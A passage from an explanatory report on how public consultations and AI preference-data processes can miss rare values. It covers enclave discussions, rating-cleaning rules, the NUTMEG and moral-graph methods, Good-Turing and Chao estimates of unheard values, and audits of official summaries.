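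Language models can also conduct the interviews. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews with either a trained non-expert or a small AI model. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

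More text gives a rare value more chances to appear, but Rogers and Carlsen did not measure whether the students expressed more values. Skipped questions are a particular concern because people may skip questions about painful experiences. Organisers could compare the two kinds of interviewer in a small trial like the one suggested earlier for questionnaires and interviews.

### Meeting separately before joining the whole group

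In an interview, people have time to speak but can't compare their experience with anyone else's. The enclave discussions described earlier make this possible by first bringing together people who share an experience. A former prisoner who hears another describe a decision based on a file they never saw may recognise the same problem in their own life and find words for it.

Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, argue that formal equality in a mixed meeting is often not enough. They cite studies showing that women, people with less education or income, and immigrants speaking a second language can be less likely to speak or influence others, even in fairly well-run forums. They recommend forming enclaves around a shared position in society rather than a shared opinion.

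Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, studied a forum on public broadband that brought together people with little political power. The participants learned about the issue, considered a range of views and persuaded outsiders that their discussions were legitimate. This shows that a separate group can work well, but a single case can't show how often that happens or whether a mixed group would have raised the same concerns.

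A consultation centred on Indigenous people began with enclaves. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Indigenous people met in regional groups, identified workable policies and helped write the questions for a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after discussion. The organisers then placed Indigenous members in half of the small discussion groups and found greater differences in policy positions in those groups than in the others.

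The difference suggests that who took part affected the discussion, but it does not measure the effect of the earlier meetings, because all the groups used the questions from those meetings. Still, letting people who have had an experience help write the questions directly addresses the problem of a missing option, because they can add their concerns before anyone else answers the questionnaire.

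### The risk of polarisation

The main objection to separate groups is that they may push their members towards more extreme views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that this could increase people's mistrust of government and of other citizens. According to Karpowitz and colleagues, views may become more extreme because people hide their doubts to protect their reputation in the group, or because they hear so many arguments for one side that they become more confident in it. The risk is greatest when members believe they share an identity, meet repeatedly and have little contact with opposing views.

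An enclave of former prisoners could meet all of these conditions. However, much of the research on polarisation concerns groups whose members already agree. For example, in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) formed each like-minded group from people who all favoured permissive immigration policies or all favoured restrictive ones. Results from such groups may not apply to people who share an experience but disagree about what to do.

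Karpowitz and colleagues recommend that members of an enclave have contact with outsiders before and after the enclave meets. The later contact can be a mixed discussion like those described in Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, where participants spent a weekend in small groups, received balanced information and could question experts. The event's researchers argue that such discussions reduce extreme polarisation.

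Polarisation also makes rare values harder to find inside the enclave. If 10% of former prisoners hold a value, a group of 12 will include about one person who holds it, on average. Someone who was the only person with a value on the main panel may also be the only one in the enclave, and may find it harder to disagree with people who share their experience.

Organisers can reduce this pressure by asking everyone to write down their concerns privately before the discussion. They can also hold several small enclaves with different chairs, as in the earlier example of ten meetings. The report to the main panel should include concerns that only one person raised, in that person's own words, as well as those the whole enclave supported.

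## Telling a rare value from noise and judging its importance

Even when someone expresses a rare value, it can look like a slip, a joke or an answer made up on the spot. Organisers can't keep every odd remark without making their list unusable, but if they delete them all, they lose the rare values they were looking for.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two AI answers, A and B. Ten of them hold a value that makes them choose B. The other 990 prefer A, but 2% of them click B by mistake. B then gets about 30 votes, ten sincere and 20 mistaken, and we can't tell which are which from the votes alone. Deleting all 30 would remove the mistakes, but it would also remove all evidence of the value from the data.

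### How cleaning rules delete rare views

One simple cleaning rule deletes any rating more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average. Suppose 99 of 100 raters score an answer around 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 8, and one rater gives it 10. That rating is more than six standard deviations from the average, so the rule deletes it. If 20 of the 100 raters had scored it around 10, the standard deviation would be about 29, and the rule would keep a rating of 10 because it would be less than two standard deviations from the average. The outcome differs only because more people agreed with the rater, who may have been equally careful in both cases.

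Majority labels also tend to hide rare values. If each item has three randomly chosen raters, those who hold a value held by 1% of people will be the majority on about three in 10,000 items. With five raters, this falls to about one in 100,000. Adding raters makes it more likely that someone with the value sees the item, but less likely that the final label reflects it.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers often confuse statistical bias with prejudice. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from an affected community may know more than the other raters, in which case the average may be the prejudiced answer. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and another study in which combined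 labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators.

They describe a better check, which uses control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. Someone guessing between two options has a 3% chance of getting five such items right. A careful rater with an unusual value will pass, as long as the value has no bearing on the control items. Developers can therefore test whether raters are paying attention without penalising them for disagreeing on contested questions.

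### Separating group disagreement from carelessness

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use statistics to tell careless answers from systematic disagreement between groups. Their model builds on an earlier one called MACE, which assumes that every item has one correct label and estimates how reliably each annotator gives it. NUTMEG allows each group of annotators to have its own correct label. It assumes that each rating came about in one of two ways:

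- The annotator paid attention and gave their group's label.
- The annotator was careless and followed a personal habit, such as usually clicking the first option, which matches the group's label only by chance.

The model estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's carefulness together by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. If several older annotators who usually agree with everyone else all call the same comment rude, the most likely explanation is a real difference between age groups. The model assigns a low carefulness estimate to an annotator who keeps disagreeing with people of every age, including their own.

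Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and assigned five of them to each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods became less accurate about the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which can treat honest disagreement as poor work.

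A second simulation varied the minority's share from 10% to 50% and the number of annotators per item from three to 15. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, and annotators were careless 10% of the time on average. With a minority of 30%, five annotators per item were enough for NUTMEG to get 92% of the minority's labels right. It did not reach that level with a minority of 10%, even with 15 annotators per item.

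The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the majority's label would be right for the minority on 80% of items. The main problem for small groups is that many items get no annotator from the group. With five annotators per item, about 83% of items get at least one annotator from a 30% minority, but only about 41% get one from a 10% minority. For a group that makes up 1% of annotators, the share is about 5%, and using 15 annotators per item would raise it only to about 14%.

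In tests on real ratings, AI models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' politeness ratings better than models trained on labels from other methods, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so these results don't cover very small groups.

NUTMEG also needs each annotator's group as an input, and it assumes that careful members of a group agree. If the groups are men and women, the model will treat a former prisoner's unusual answers as carelessness. Making former prisoners a separate group doesn't solve this if only 10% of them hold the value. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they rate instead, but did not test this.

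### Answers without an opinion behind them

Careful people can also give answers that don't reflect any settled view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Survey researchers call these *non-attitudes*, answers that people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings of AI answers are non-attitudes. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

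Non-attitudes differ from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Changes in wording can also shift scores. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100, included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

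Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They measured inconsistency separately for each topic, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within the topic / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates requests on the same topic more alike than unrelated requests, which the researchers take as a sign of a stable view. Removing the raters with high ratios flipped the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

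This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered judgments are better. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per request. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the judgment on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Some of the flips may therefore come from using a smaller, different set of people. They say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the AI models trained on the ratings.

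### Whether the filter removes minorities

Race, gender, age, income, political views and religion barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably doesn't remove many more people from one large demographic group than from another. But the analysis covered only 97 people, and a group that size would include, on average, about one person with a value held by 1% of the population. It also didn't include data on experiences such as exile or imprisonment.

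The filter was much more likely to drop people who saw less harm in the requests, because inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have sincerely held a more permissive view.

It can also make a precise value look like inconsistency, because it compares ratings of different requests, not repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose a refugee rates five requests about privacy. Four seem harmless and get 10 each, but the fifth involves storing the names of relatives who stayed behind and gets 95. The variance of these ratings is 1,156. If random sets of the refugee's ratings have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 1.9, so the refugee looks very inconsistent, even though they may have applied the same value carefully to all five requests.

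Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can exclude valid answers. A developer can reduce this risk by setting dissenting answers aside for checking instead of deleting them.

### Checking a value that one person mentioned

Organisers can't investigate every odd answer in depth, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest check.

1. **Ask again.** In the example with answers A and B, all ten holders would choose B a second time, but only 2% of the 20 people who chose it by mistake would do so. The sincere share of the votes for B would rise from about a third to 96%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items in between, so that people don't simply remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each costs $250. A random 5% would usually miss the item that matters, so a developer looking for rare values should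 repeat the items on which people dissented. Rewording the question can also reveal whether someone misread it.

2. **Ask what the person meant.** Someone who preferred the less encouraging of two replies to a sick person may not want others to press hope on patients, or may simply like short answers. A follow-up interview can separate these reasons if the interviewer doesn't suggest one. Since people can invent a plausible principle afterwards, an account of something that happened to them is better evidence. The interviewer can also ask when the value would not apply and what the person would give up for it.

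3. **Look for a second holder.** The best place to look is the group in which the value arose. If 10% of former prisoners hold it, talking to 29 more of them gives a 95% chance of finding another holder, whereas hearing a 1% value twice in a random sample takes 473 participants. Here too, the open question should come first, so that people don't simply agree with the interviewer.

None of these checks can prove that a value is not real. A person who changes their answer may hold a value they haven't fully worked out yet. Failing to find a second holder is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how common the value is. Suppose organisers think there is an even chance that a remark reflects a value held by 10% of a group. If none of 29 further members holds it, that chance falls to about 5%. But if only 2% of the group hold the value, 29 further members would include no holder 56% of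 the time.

Organisers should therefore keep such a value on the list and mark it as unconfirmed. They should also count the values that came up only once, because these suggest that other values remain unheard.

### Four ways to judge importance

Once organisers are satisfied that someone holds a value, they still have to decide how much attention it deserves. For example, 300 of 1,000 participants might say that a chatbot's answers are too long, while three say that the chatbot should never store the names of relatives abroad.

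Ranking by *frequency of mention* puts the complaint about length far ahead. This helps estimate how many people a change would please, but it always puts a rare value near the bottom.

*Strength of feeling* could reverse the order. The three people might rate their concern 10 out of 10, while most of the 300 rate theirs 3. But some people give everything a 10, and anyone who knows that high scores bring influence has a reason to exaggerate. Organisers can limit this by giving each person 100 points to divide among all their concerns. Even then, a person with one concern will give it more points than a person with five equally serious ones.

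*Severity* means how bad the consequences would be for the people affected if the process ignored the value. A leaked list of names that could put a family in prison is more severe than a long answer that wastes a minute. Severity doesn't depend on how many people mentioned the value, and organisers can check it against evidence, such as whether a government has used lists of this kind. As with the disease surveillance described earlier, they can multiply the harm by its likelihood. This works less well when a value is about respect, because a prisoner who never sees their file may be wronged without suffering measurable harm.

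*Endorsement by others who learn the reasons* tests whether people who lack the experience behind a value come to agree with it. If a refugee explains the danger and 800 of the other 997 participants then agree, the value has much wider support than its three mentions suggested. But the result may depend on how well someone explains the reasons, and some values may be hard to appreciate without the experience.

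Severity is the best guide to which rare values organisers should investigate first, because they can assess it before anyone else has heard of those values. Informed endorsement is more useful when a group has to decide what to do.

### Moral graphs

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents *moral graph elicitation*, a process built around informed endorsement. Participants describe their values to a chatbot, then judge which of two values is wiser for a particular situation. Their judgments form a network called the *moral graph*, in which arrows point from values judged less wise to those judged wiser.

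Here, one value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. In the trial, for example, participants judged that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because curiosity better serves the same aim, achievement.

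The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. It had four steps:

1. *Describing a value.* Each participant chose one of three questions to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking about abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do homework, or a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6, 2021. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a good reply should take into account, asking for personal stories or role models if the participant offered only a slogan. It then wrote a "values card" listing what someone with that value pays attention to.
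2. *Merging duplicates.* If a new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted.
3. *Comparing values.* GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
4. *Drawing arrows.* An arrow required broad agreement. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, the researchers dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. This happened to only two of the 71 with enough votes.

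The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Under PageRank, a value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating a low one. Suppose 40 people judge A wiser than B, and five judge D wiser than A. Counting votes puts A first with 40. In a common version of PageRank, each value starts with 0.15 and passes 85% of its score to the value that beats it. B then has 0.15, A has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and D has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39, so D comes first.

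PageRank could help a rare value, because a value can rise to the top without many people having thought of it. The researchers looked for such a case among 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This result is promising, but it covers only one value, which about 13 people expressed. The researchers don't show how the 19 other values in the same conversations fared.

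About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The process also scored higher than two comparison exercises on Polis, the voting website used in Collective Constitutional AI. However, participants judged the process before it had any consequences, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph affects how real models behave.

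### Objections to the moral graph

Since GPT-4 wrote the stories, participants may have responded to the quality of the writing rather than to the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and other research suggests it is real. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment of one moral dilemma, and 37% of another, after reading a language model's counterarguments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument. If the same happens with the stories, a vote for the "wiser" value doesn't show that the voter found the reasons convincing.

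Organisers could test this by having the model write equally persuasive stories in both directions. If participants call the person wiser whichever way the story goes, their votes are weak evidence about the values. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the invented stories with participants' own accounts of how their values changed. This would suit experiential values particularly well, because the story would include the experience.

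A rare value can also get lost before anyone votes on it. In a transcript the researchers published, a Christian participant objected to a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, because it would also apply to other religions. The participant eventually accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the chatbot submitted it without that condition. Many people would reject the condition, but without it the card doesn't reflect what the participant believed.

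Merging can cause similar losses. In a follow-up, 95% of participants said that their merged card represented them well. In a sample of 500, the other 5% would be 25 people, and they could include all of the roughly five people who hold a value found in 1% of the sample.

Even a correctly recorded value may not get enough votes. The 500 participants judged three stories each, for a total of 1,500 judgments, but 85 values can form 3,570 pairs. If a value first appears near the end, few participants are left to consider it. Organisers looking for rare values should therefore collect all the cards first and hold the comparisons in a second round.

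The researchers list further limits. All the participants were American, and values may not converge as easily elsewhere. Some questions are about who wins and who loses, so no wiser value will satisfy both sides. Such conflicts should appear in the graph as loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The graph contained only one small loop, but the trial covered just three questions.

### What became of the method

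The trial produced a graph but no AI model trained on it. The institute planned a second graph covering 100 situations, with participants from around the world. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues reported that they were training a model on a new, larger graph. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* sought money to fine-tune an open-source model on synthetic data. The project raised $5,550, and the funding site lists it as complete. All three researchers later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with a much larger group (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). *Full-Stack Alignment* applies what it calls "thick models of value" to institutions as well as AI systems.

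## Auditing which values were missed

Participants can compare and rank only the values that somebody has raised. To find out what is missing, organisers have to audit the whole process, from the first invitation to the final report. The audit has five steps:

| Step | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the people at each stage | Population statistics, registration forms, attendance lists, transcripts | The stage at which each group dropped out |
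| 2. Estimate what nobody mentioned | The number of people who mentioned each value | A minimum number of unheard values |
| 3. Interpret silence | The number of random participants | The largest share of people who could plausibly have voiced a given value |
| 4. Test recall | A list of values from separate interviews | The share of that list that came up in the process |
| 5. Trace values to the summary | Original statements, categories, final report | The point at which each recorded value disappeared |

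Organisers should plan the audit before they send the first letter, because they can't easily reconstruct some of these data later.

### Step 1: Compare the people at each stage

The first step is to work out each group's share of the population, the invitees, the pool, the panel and the speakers. Griffin, Abdel-Monem and colleagues did much of this in *Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events* (2015), using a 2008 discussion of the city budget in Lincoln, Nebraska. Interviewers called random landline numbers, surveyed 605 people and invited 286 of them to the discussion. Of those invited, 102 agreed to come and 51 attended.

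| | City | Completed the survey | Agreed to come | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 19–24 | 17% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Aged 25–34 | 22% | 10% | 13% | 2% |
| Aged 65 and over | 14% | 24% | 24% | 35% |
| Men | 50% | 46% | 52% | 65% |
| No education beyond high school diploma | 23% | 15% | 12% | 4% |

*The last row covers people aged 25 and over whose highest qualification was a high school diploma*

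The two youngest groups each got 2% of the places, but for different reasons. Hardly anyone aged 19 to 24 completed the survey, perhaps partly because the interviewers didn't call mobile phones. Thirteen people aged 25 to 34 agreed to come, but only one did. Calling mobile phones might have helped with the first group, while reminders or childcare might have helped more with the second. Comparing only the attendees with the city's population would not have revealed this difference.

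Neither random calls nor open recruitment guaranteed a balanced group. For a similar event in 2009, the city advertised a web survey open to anyone, and the 93 people who attended were again older and better educated than the public.

Organisers should also check combinations of characteristics, preferably in the pool, where the numbers are larger. Suppose women under 35 without a degree make up 5% of the population. A panel of 40 drawn at random from the public would include two on average, but it would include none 13% of the time, so their absence is weak evidence of a problem. A random pool of 400 would include 20 on average. If the actual pool includes only six, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 random draws would include six or fewer.

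At least one of the characteristics should have had no quota. If the selection program forces the panel to match the population on age, that match shows little about anything else. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, checked a personality trait at nine Austrian assemblies about the lessons of the pandemic, to which the national statistics office had invited 14,999 people. Participants believed more strongly than respondents to a separate population survey that their own actions determine what happens to them. Someone whom officials have repeatedly ignored may well lack that belief, and may have learned something from the experience that the participants haven't.

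Bechtold and colleagues also varied the invitation letter. A version that stressed personal perspectives, instead of asking for ideas and solutions, attracted more applicants and brought participants closer to the population on this trait. Organisers can compare their own participants with the population in this way by copying a question from a national survey onto the registration form.

Checking many characteristics will produce some false alarms. In Lincoln, only one of 12 comparisons of trust across the two events was significant. People who attended the 2008 event were less likely than those who stayed away to think that city officials had residents' best interests in mind. If the 12 comparisons were independent and none reflected a real difference, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

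The last comparison is between the people who attended and those who spoke. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) matched speakers at US city council meetings with registered voters. About one voter in 1,000 takes part in a given year, and those who do are more likely to be older, white and Democratic, and less likely to be women. In an earlier study of planning meetings around Boston, researchers found 83% of 3,123 speakers in the voter records. They couldn't compare the other 17%, some of whom may not have had the right to vote.

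Panel organisers can compare the transcript with participants' private lists of concerns, like those suggested earlier for enclaves. If participants write down 50 concerns and voice 30 of them, the disclosure rate is about 60%. The true rate may be lower, since some people won't write down a sensitive concern either.

### Step 2: Estimate what nobody mentioned

The second step uses the values that came up rarely to estimate how many never came up. Suppose participants made 2,000 mentions of 180 distinct values, counting each person at most once per value. They mentioned 60 of the values once and 20 twice.

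Imagine removing one of the 2,000 mentions at random and looking for its value among the other 1,999. The value will be missing only if nobody else mentioned it, which is true of 60 mentions out of 2,000, or 3%. The next mention should behave much like the one removed, so it has about a 3% chance of introducing a new value. The values already heard account for the other 97% of what people would say. This is the *Good-Turing* estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

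coverage of mentions = 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of values mentioned once and n is the total number of mentions. Biologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a community their samples have missed. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) derives it without assuming anything about how common the different species are.

The *Chao lower bound* estimates how many values make up the missing 3%. Common values add little to this estimate because they would have come up anyway. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that rare species carry almost all the information about undetected ones.

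Suppose first that all the rare values are equally common, with an average of λ mentions each in a sample of this size. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of values mentioned zero times, once and twice. By the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, f₁/f₀ is λ and f₂/f₁ is λ/2. The organisers know that f₂/f₁ is 20/60, or 1/3, so λ is 2/3. The number of unheard values is therefore 60 divided by 2/3, which is 90. The general formula is

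unheard values ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

(The full version multiplies this by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference here.) Some rare values are much rarer than others, and nearly all of the very rarest go unmentioned, so the formula tends to give too low a number. It is therefore a lower bound, although chance can push the estimate up or down in any one sample.

The 97% and the 90 unheard values are consistent. In a sample of 2,000 mentions, each unheard value would get about two thirds of a mention on average, so the 90 together would account for about 60 mentions, or 3%. The next value a participant mentions will almost always be one already heard, yet participants have mentioned only 180 of at least 270 values, or two thirds at most. Organisers who publish the 97% should therefore publish the 90 next to it.

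The unheard values are also very rare. If 500 people each mentioned four values, about one person in 750 would mention a typical unheard value.

The same counts can help organisers decide whether to recruit more people. The next 200 mentions should bring in about six new values (3% of 200). For a second sample as large as the first, Good and Toulmin's formula estimates the number of new values as f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) reports that the naturalist Corbet trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. From these and the counts for more common species, the formula predicts 75 new species in another two years of trapping. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), the formula can become unstable when the extra sample is larger than the original.

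### How categories change the estimate

Both estimates depend heavily on how coders define a distinct value. The next table starts with the same 2,000 mentions each time.

| What the coders do | Distinct values | Mentioned once | Mentioned twice | Coverage of mentions | Unheard values, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original categories | 180 | 60 | 20 | 97% | 90 |
| Merge 30 values mentioned once into common ones | 150 | 30 | 20 | 98.5% | 22 |
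| Merge 20 values mentioned once into ten pairs | 170 | 40 | 30 | 98% | 27 |
| Split ten values mentioned twice into two each | 190 | 80 | 10 | 96% | 320 |

The estimated number of unheard values ranges from 22 to 320, depending on whether the same responses are sorted into broad or narrow categories. Organisers should therefore publish the estimates for both.

Deleting odd remarks has an even larger effect. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* describes two common programs for cleaning genetic data, one that removes sequences that appear only once and one that keeps them. If organisers deleted all 60 values mentioned once, the formulas would give 100% coverage and no unheard values, so a perfect score can result from deleting the evidence that values were missed.

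Keeping mistakes, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If 20 of the 60 values mentioned once are misunderstandings, only 40 are real, and the estimate of unheard values should be 40, not 90. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applies a correction by Chiu and Chao, who estimate the true number of species seen once from the numbers seen two, three and four times. The insect study subtracted this estimate from the observed number and removed the surplus at random from the species seen once. For values, it is safer to ask participants what they meant, because random removal could delete a real value.

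Even with clean data, different methods can give very different estimates. In one of the list studies described earlier, 63 people named 143 fabrics. Weller and colleagues estimated the total at 210 with one method and 753 with another. Organisers should treat a large estimate as a reason to keep looking, not as an exact count. A small estimate covers only what more participants of the same kind would say in the same setting, not what people who never volunteer would say.

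### Step 3: Work out what silence rules out

The previous step estimates how many values nobody has named. The third step applies when organisers already have a particular value in mind, such as a patient's wish that others not push them to be hopeful, and find that no participant voiced it.

Let q be the share of people who would voice the value if they took part, which is pd in the detection formula. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which the chance that none of n participants mentions it, (1 − q)^n, is 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this bound is about 3/n when q is small. If none of 300 participants mentions the value, organisers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of people like the participants would mention it.

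This bound applies to the share of people who would *voice* the value, which can be much smaller than the share who hold it. If only a quarter of the people who hold it would voice it, the bound on the share who hold it is four times as high.

| Random participants, all silent | Upper bound on the share who would voice it | Upper bound on prevalence if a quarter of holders would voice it |
|---|---|---|
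| 30 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% |

People who hold the value may also be less willing to take part. If they accept invitations half as often as everyone else, and only a quarter of those who take part would mention the value, about 21% of the public could hold it even though none of 100 participants raised it. A report that says "nobody raised this" should give the number of participants and the assumed disclosure rate.

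The bound becomes weaker when organisers check many values at once. If 50 values went unmentioned, the bound must rise from 3/n to about 6.9/n to hold for all of them with 95% confidence.

### Step 4: Test recall against an independent list

In the fourth step, organisers compare their results with a separate list of values. *Recall* is the share of values on that list that also came up in the process. The list should come from people the process did not target. For example, a researcher could interview ten carers, ten former prisoners and ten refugees, none of whom had been invited to take part in the process.

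Suppose these interviews produce 50 values. Two coders search the record of the process for each one and find 30, so recall is 60%. With only 50 values, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The coders should use the same level of detail for both lists, because a broad value like "privacy" will match almost anything and a narrow one like "never store the names of my relatives" will match very little.

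The 20 missing values are often more useful than the percentage. Organisers can put them to the panel if it is still meeting, or record them in the report if it isn't. They can also check whether most of the missing values came from one group, which would suggest where to recruit next time.

The overlap gives another estimate of the total number of values. Weller and colleagues explain the idea with two people listing illnesses. One names 15, the other names 31, and five appear on both lists, so the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5 = 93. With 180 values from the process, 50 from the interviews and 30 on both lists, the estimate is 180 × 50 / 30 = 300.

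This calculation assumes that a value's appearance on one list doesn't affect its chance of appearing on the other. If the same charity helped recruit for both, the lists will overlap too much, and both the recall and the estimated total will be misleading. If the interviews concentrate on people with unusual experiences, the overlap will be too small to represent the whole public, but it will still show how well the process served those people.

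### Whether language models can supply the list

Interviews take time, so organisers may want to ask a language model to play the missing participants instead. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that does this during a meeting. The researchers used it at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The organisers had not chosen the students by lot, and the researchers used the resulting unrepresentative group to test whether the tool could raise absent viewpoints.

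A simulated participant can be useful in such a meeting even if it is inaccurate, because delegates can consider a new argument whoever makes it. An audit demands more accuracy, because its list must contain values that real people hold and that the process might have missed. The evidence described earlier is discouraging. A small OpenAI model argued from experience far less often than people did, and different models' answers were much more alike than people's preferences. Stronger models may do better, but they can still only learn from experiences that someone has described.

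A model's list is therefore better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. If it includes a value that the process missed, and a former prisoner confirms holding it, the organisers have found a gap. But if the process found everything on the model's list, both may have covered only the familiar values. Organisers can measure this risk by first checking how many of the values named in interviews the model also produces. If it produces only 20 of 50, its list can't replace the interviews.

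### Step 5: Trace values from statements to the summary

The last step is to trace what happened to the values that participants did express. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on AI strategy. The government used language models, with human review, to classify the responses, and drew on the results when drafting its report. Mahajan compared 2,496 responses about education and 2,757 about safety and trust with the official six-sentence summary of each topic.

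A language model turned every response and summary sentence into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. Mahajan scored each response by its similarity to the closest summary sentence, then replaced the official summary with six randomly chosen responses and repeated this 2,000 times. On education, the average score was 0.514 with the official summary and 0.565 with the random responses. On safety and trust, the averages were 0.533 and 0.579.

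Six random responses came closer to what people wrote than the official summaries did. But some of the difference may be due to style, because members of the public write more like one another than like a government report. Mahajan acknowledges that the score can't distinguish leaving a view out from generalising it fairly, as when "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becomes "concerns about job displacement".

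Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on safety and trust. These percentages mean little, because Mahajan counts as excluded anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of people fall below that line in any bell-shaped distribution. The differences between groups of similar responses are better evidence.

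| Main theme of the responses | Number of responses | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of technology and oversight | 193 | 88% |
| Critique of educational technology | 173 | 79% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly excluded critics of AI. The top two rows support this, but the summary on education covered most sceptics well, and half of those who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the line. How people wrote also seems to matter. Short responses scored lower. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the line both times, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated.

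Similarity scores are less useful for rare values. A refugee's request that no system store relatives' names would score as similar to any sentence about privacy, even one that doesn't address the request. Auditors therefore need to trace rare values by hand, starting with those that only one or two people mentioned.

| Original statement | Category | Final summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never store the names of my relatives abroad | Privacy | "Participants want strong data protection" | Lost in the summary |
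| Show people their file before deciding about them | Transparency | "Some want people to see their file before a decision" | Kept |
| Don't press hope on patients who haven't asked for it | Friendly tone | "Participants want warm, encouraging answers" | Reversed |

Organisers can test whether a summary covers a participant's statement by asking whether someone who read only the summary would know what that participant wanted institutions or AI systems to do differently. The participant is often the best judge, so organisers can send each person the sentence meant to cover their statement and ask whether it does.

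### Auditing which questions reach the experts

Values can also disappear during a deliberation. In a deliberative poll, small groups propose questions for a panel of experts, but a moderator has time for only some of the questions. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited 12 such sessions from three polls on American democracy and AI.

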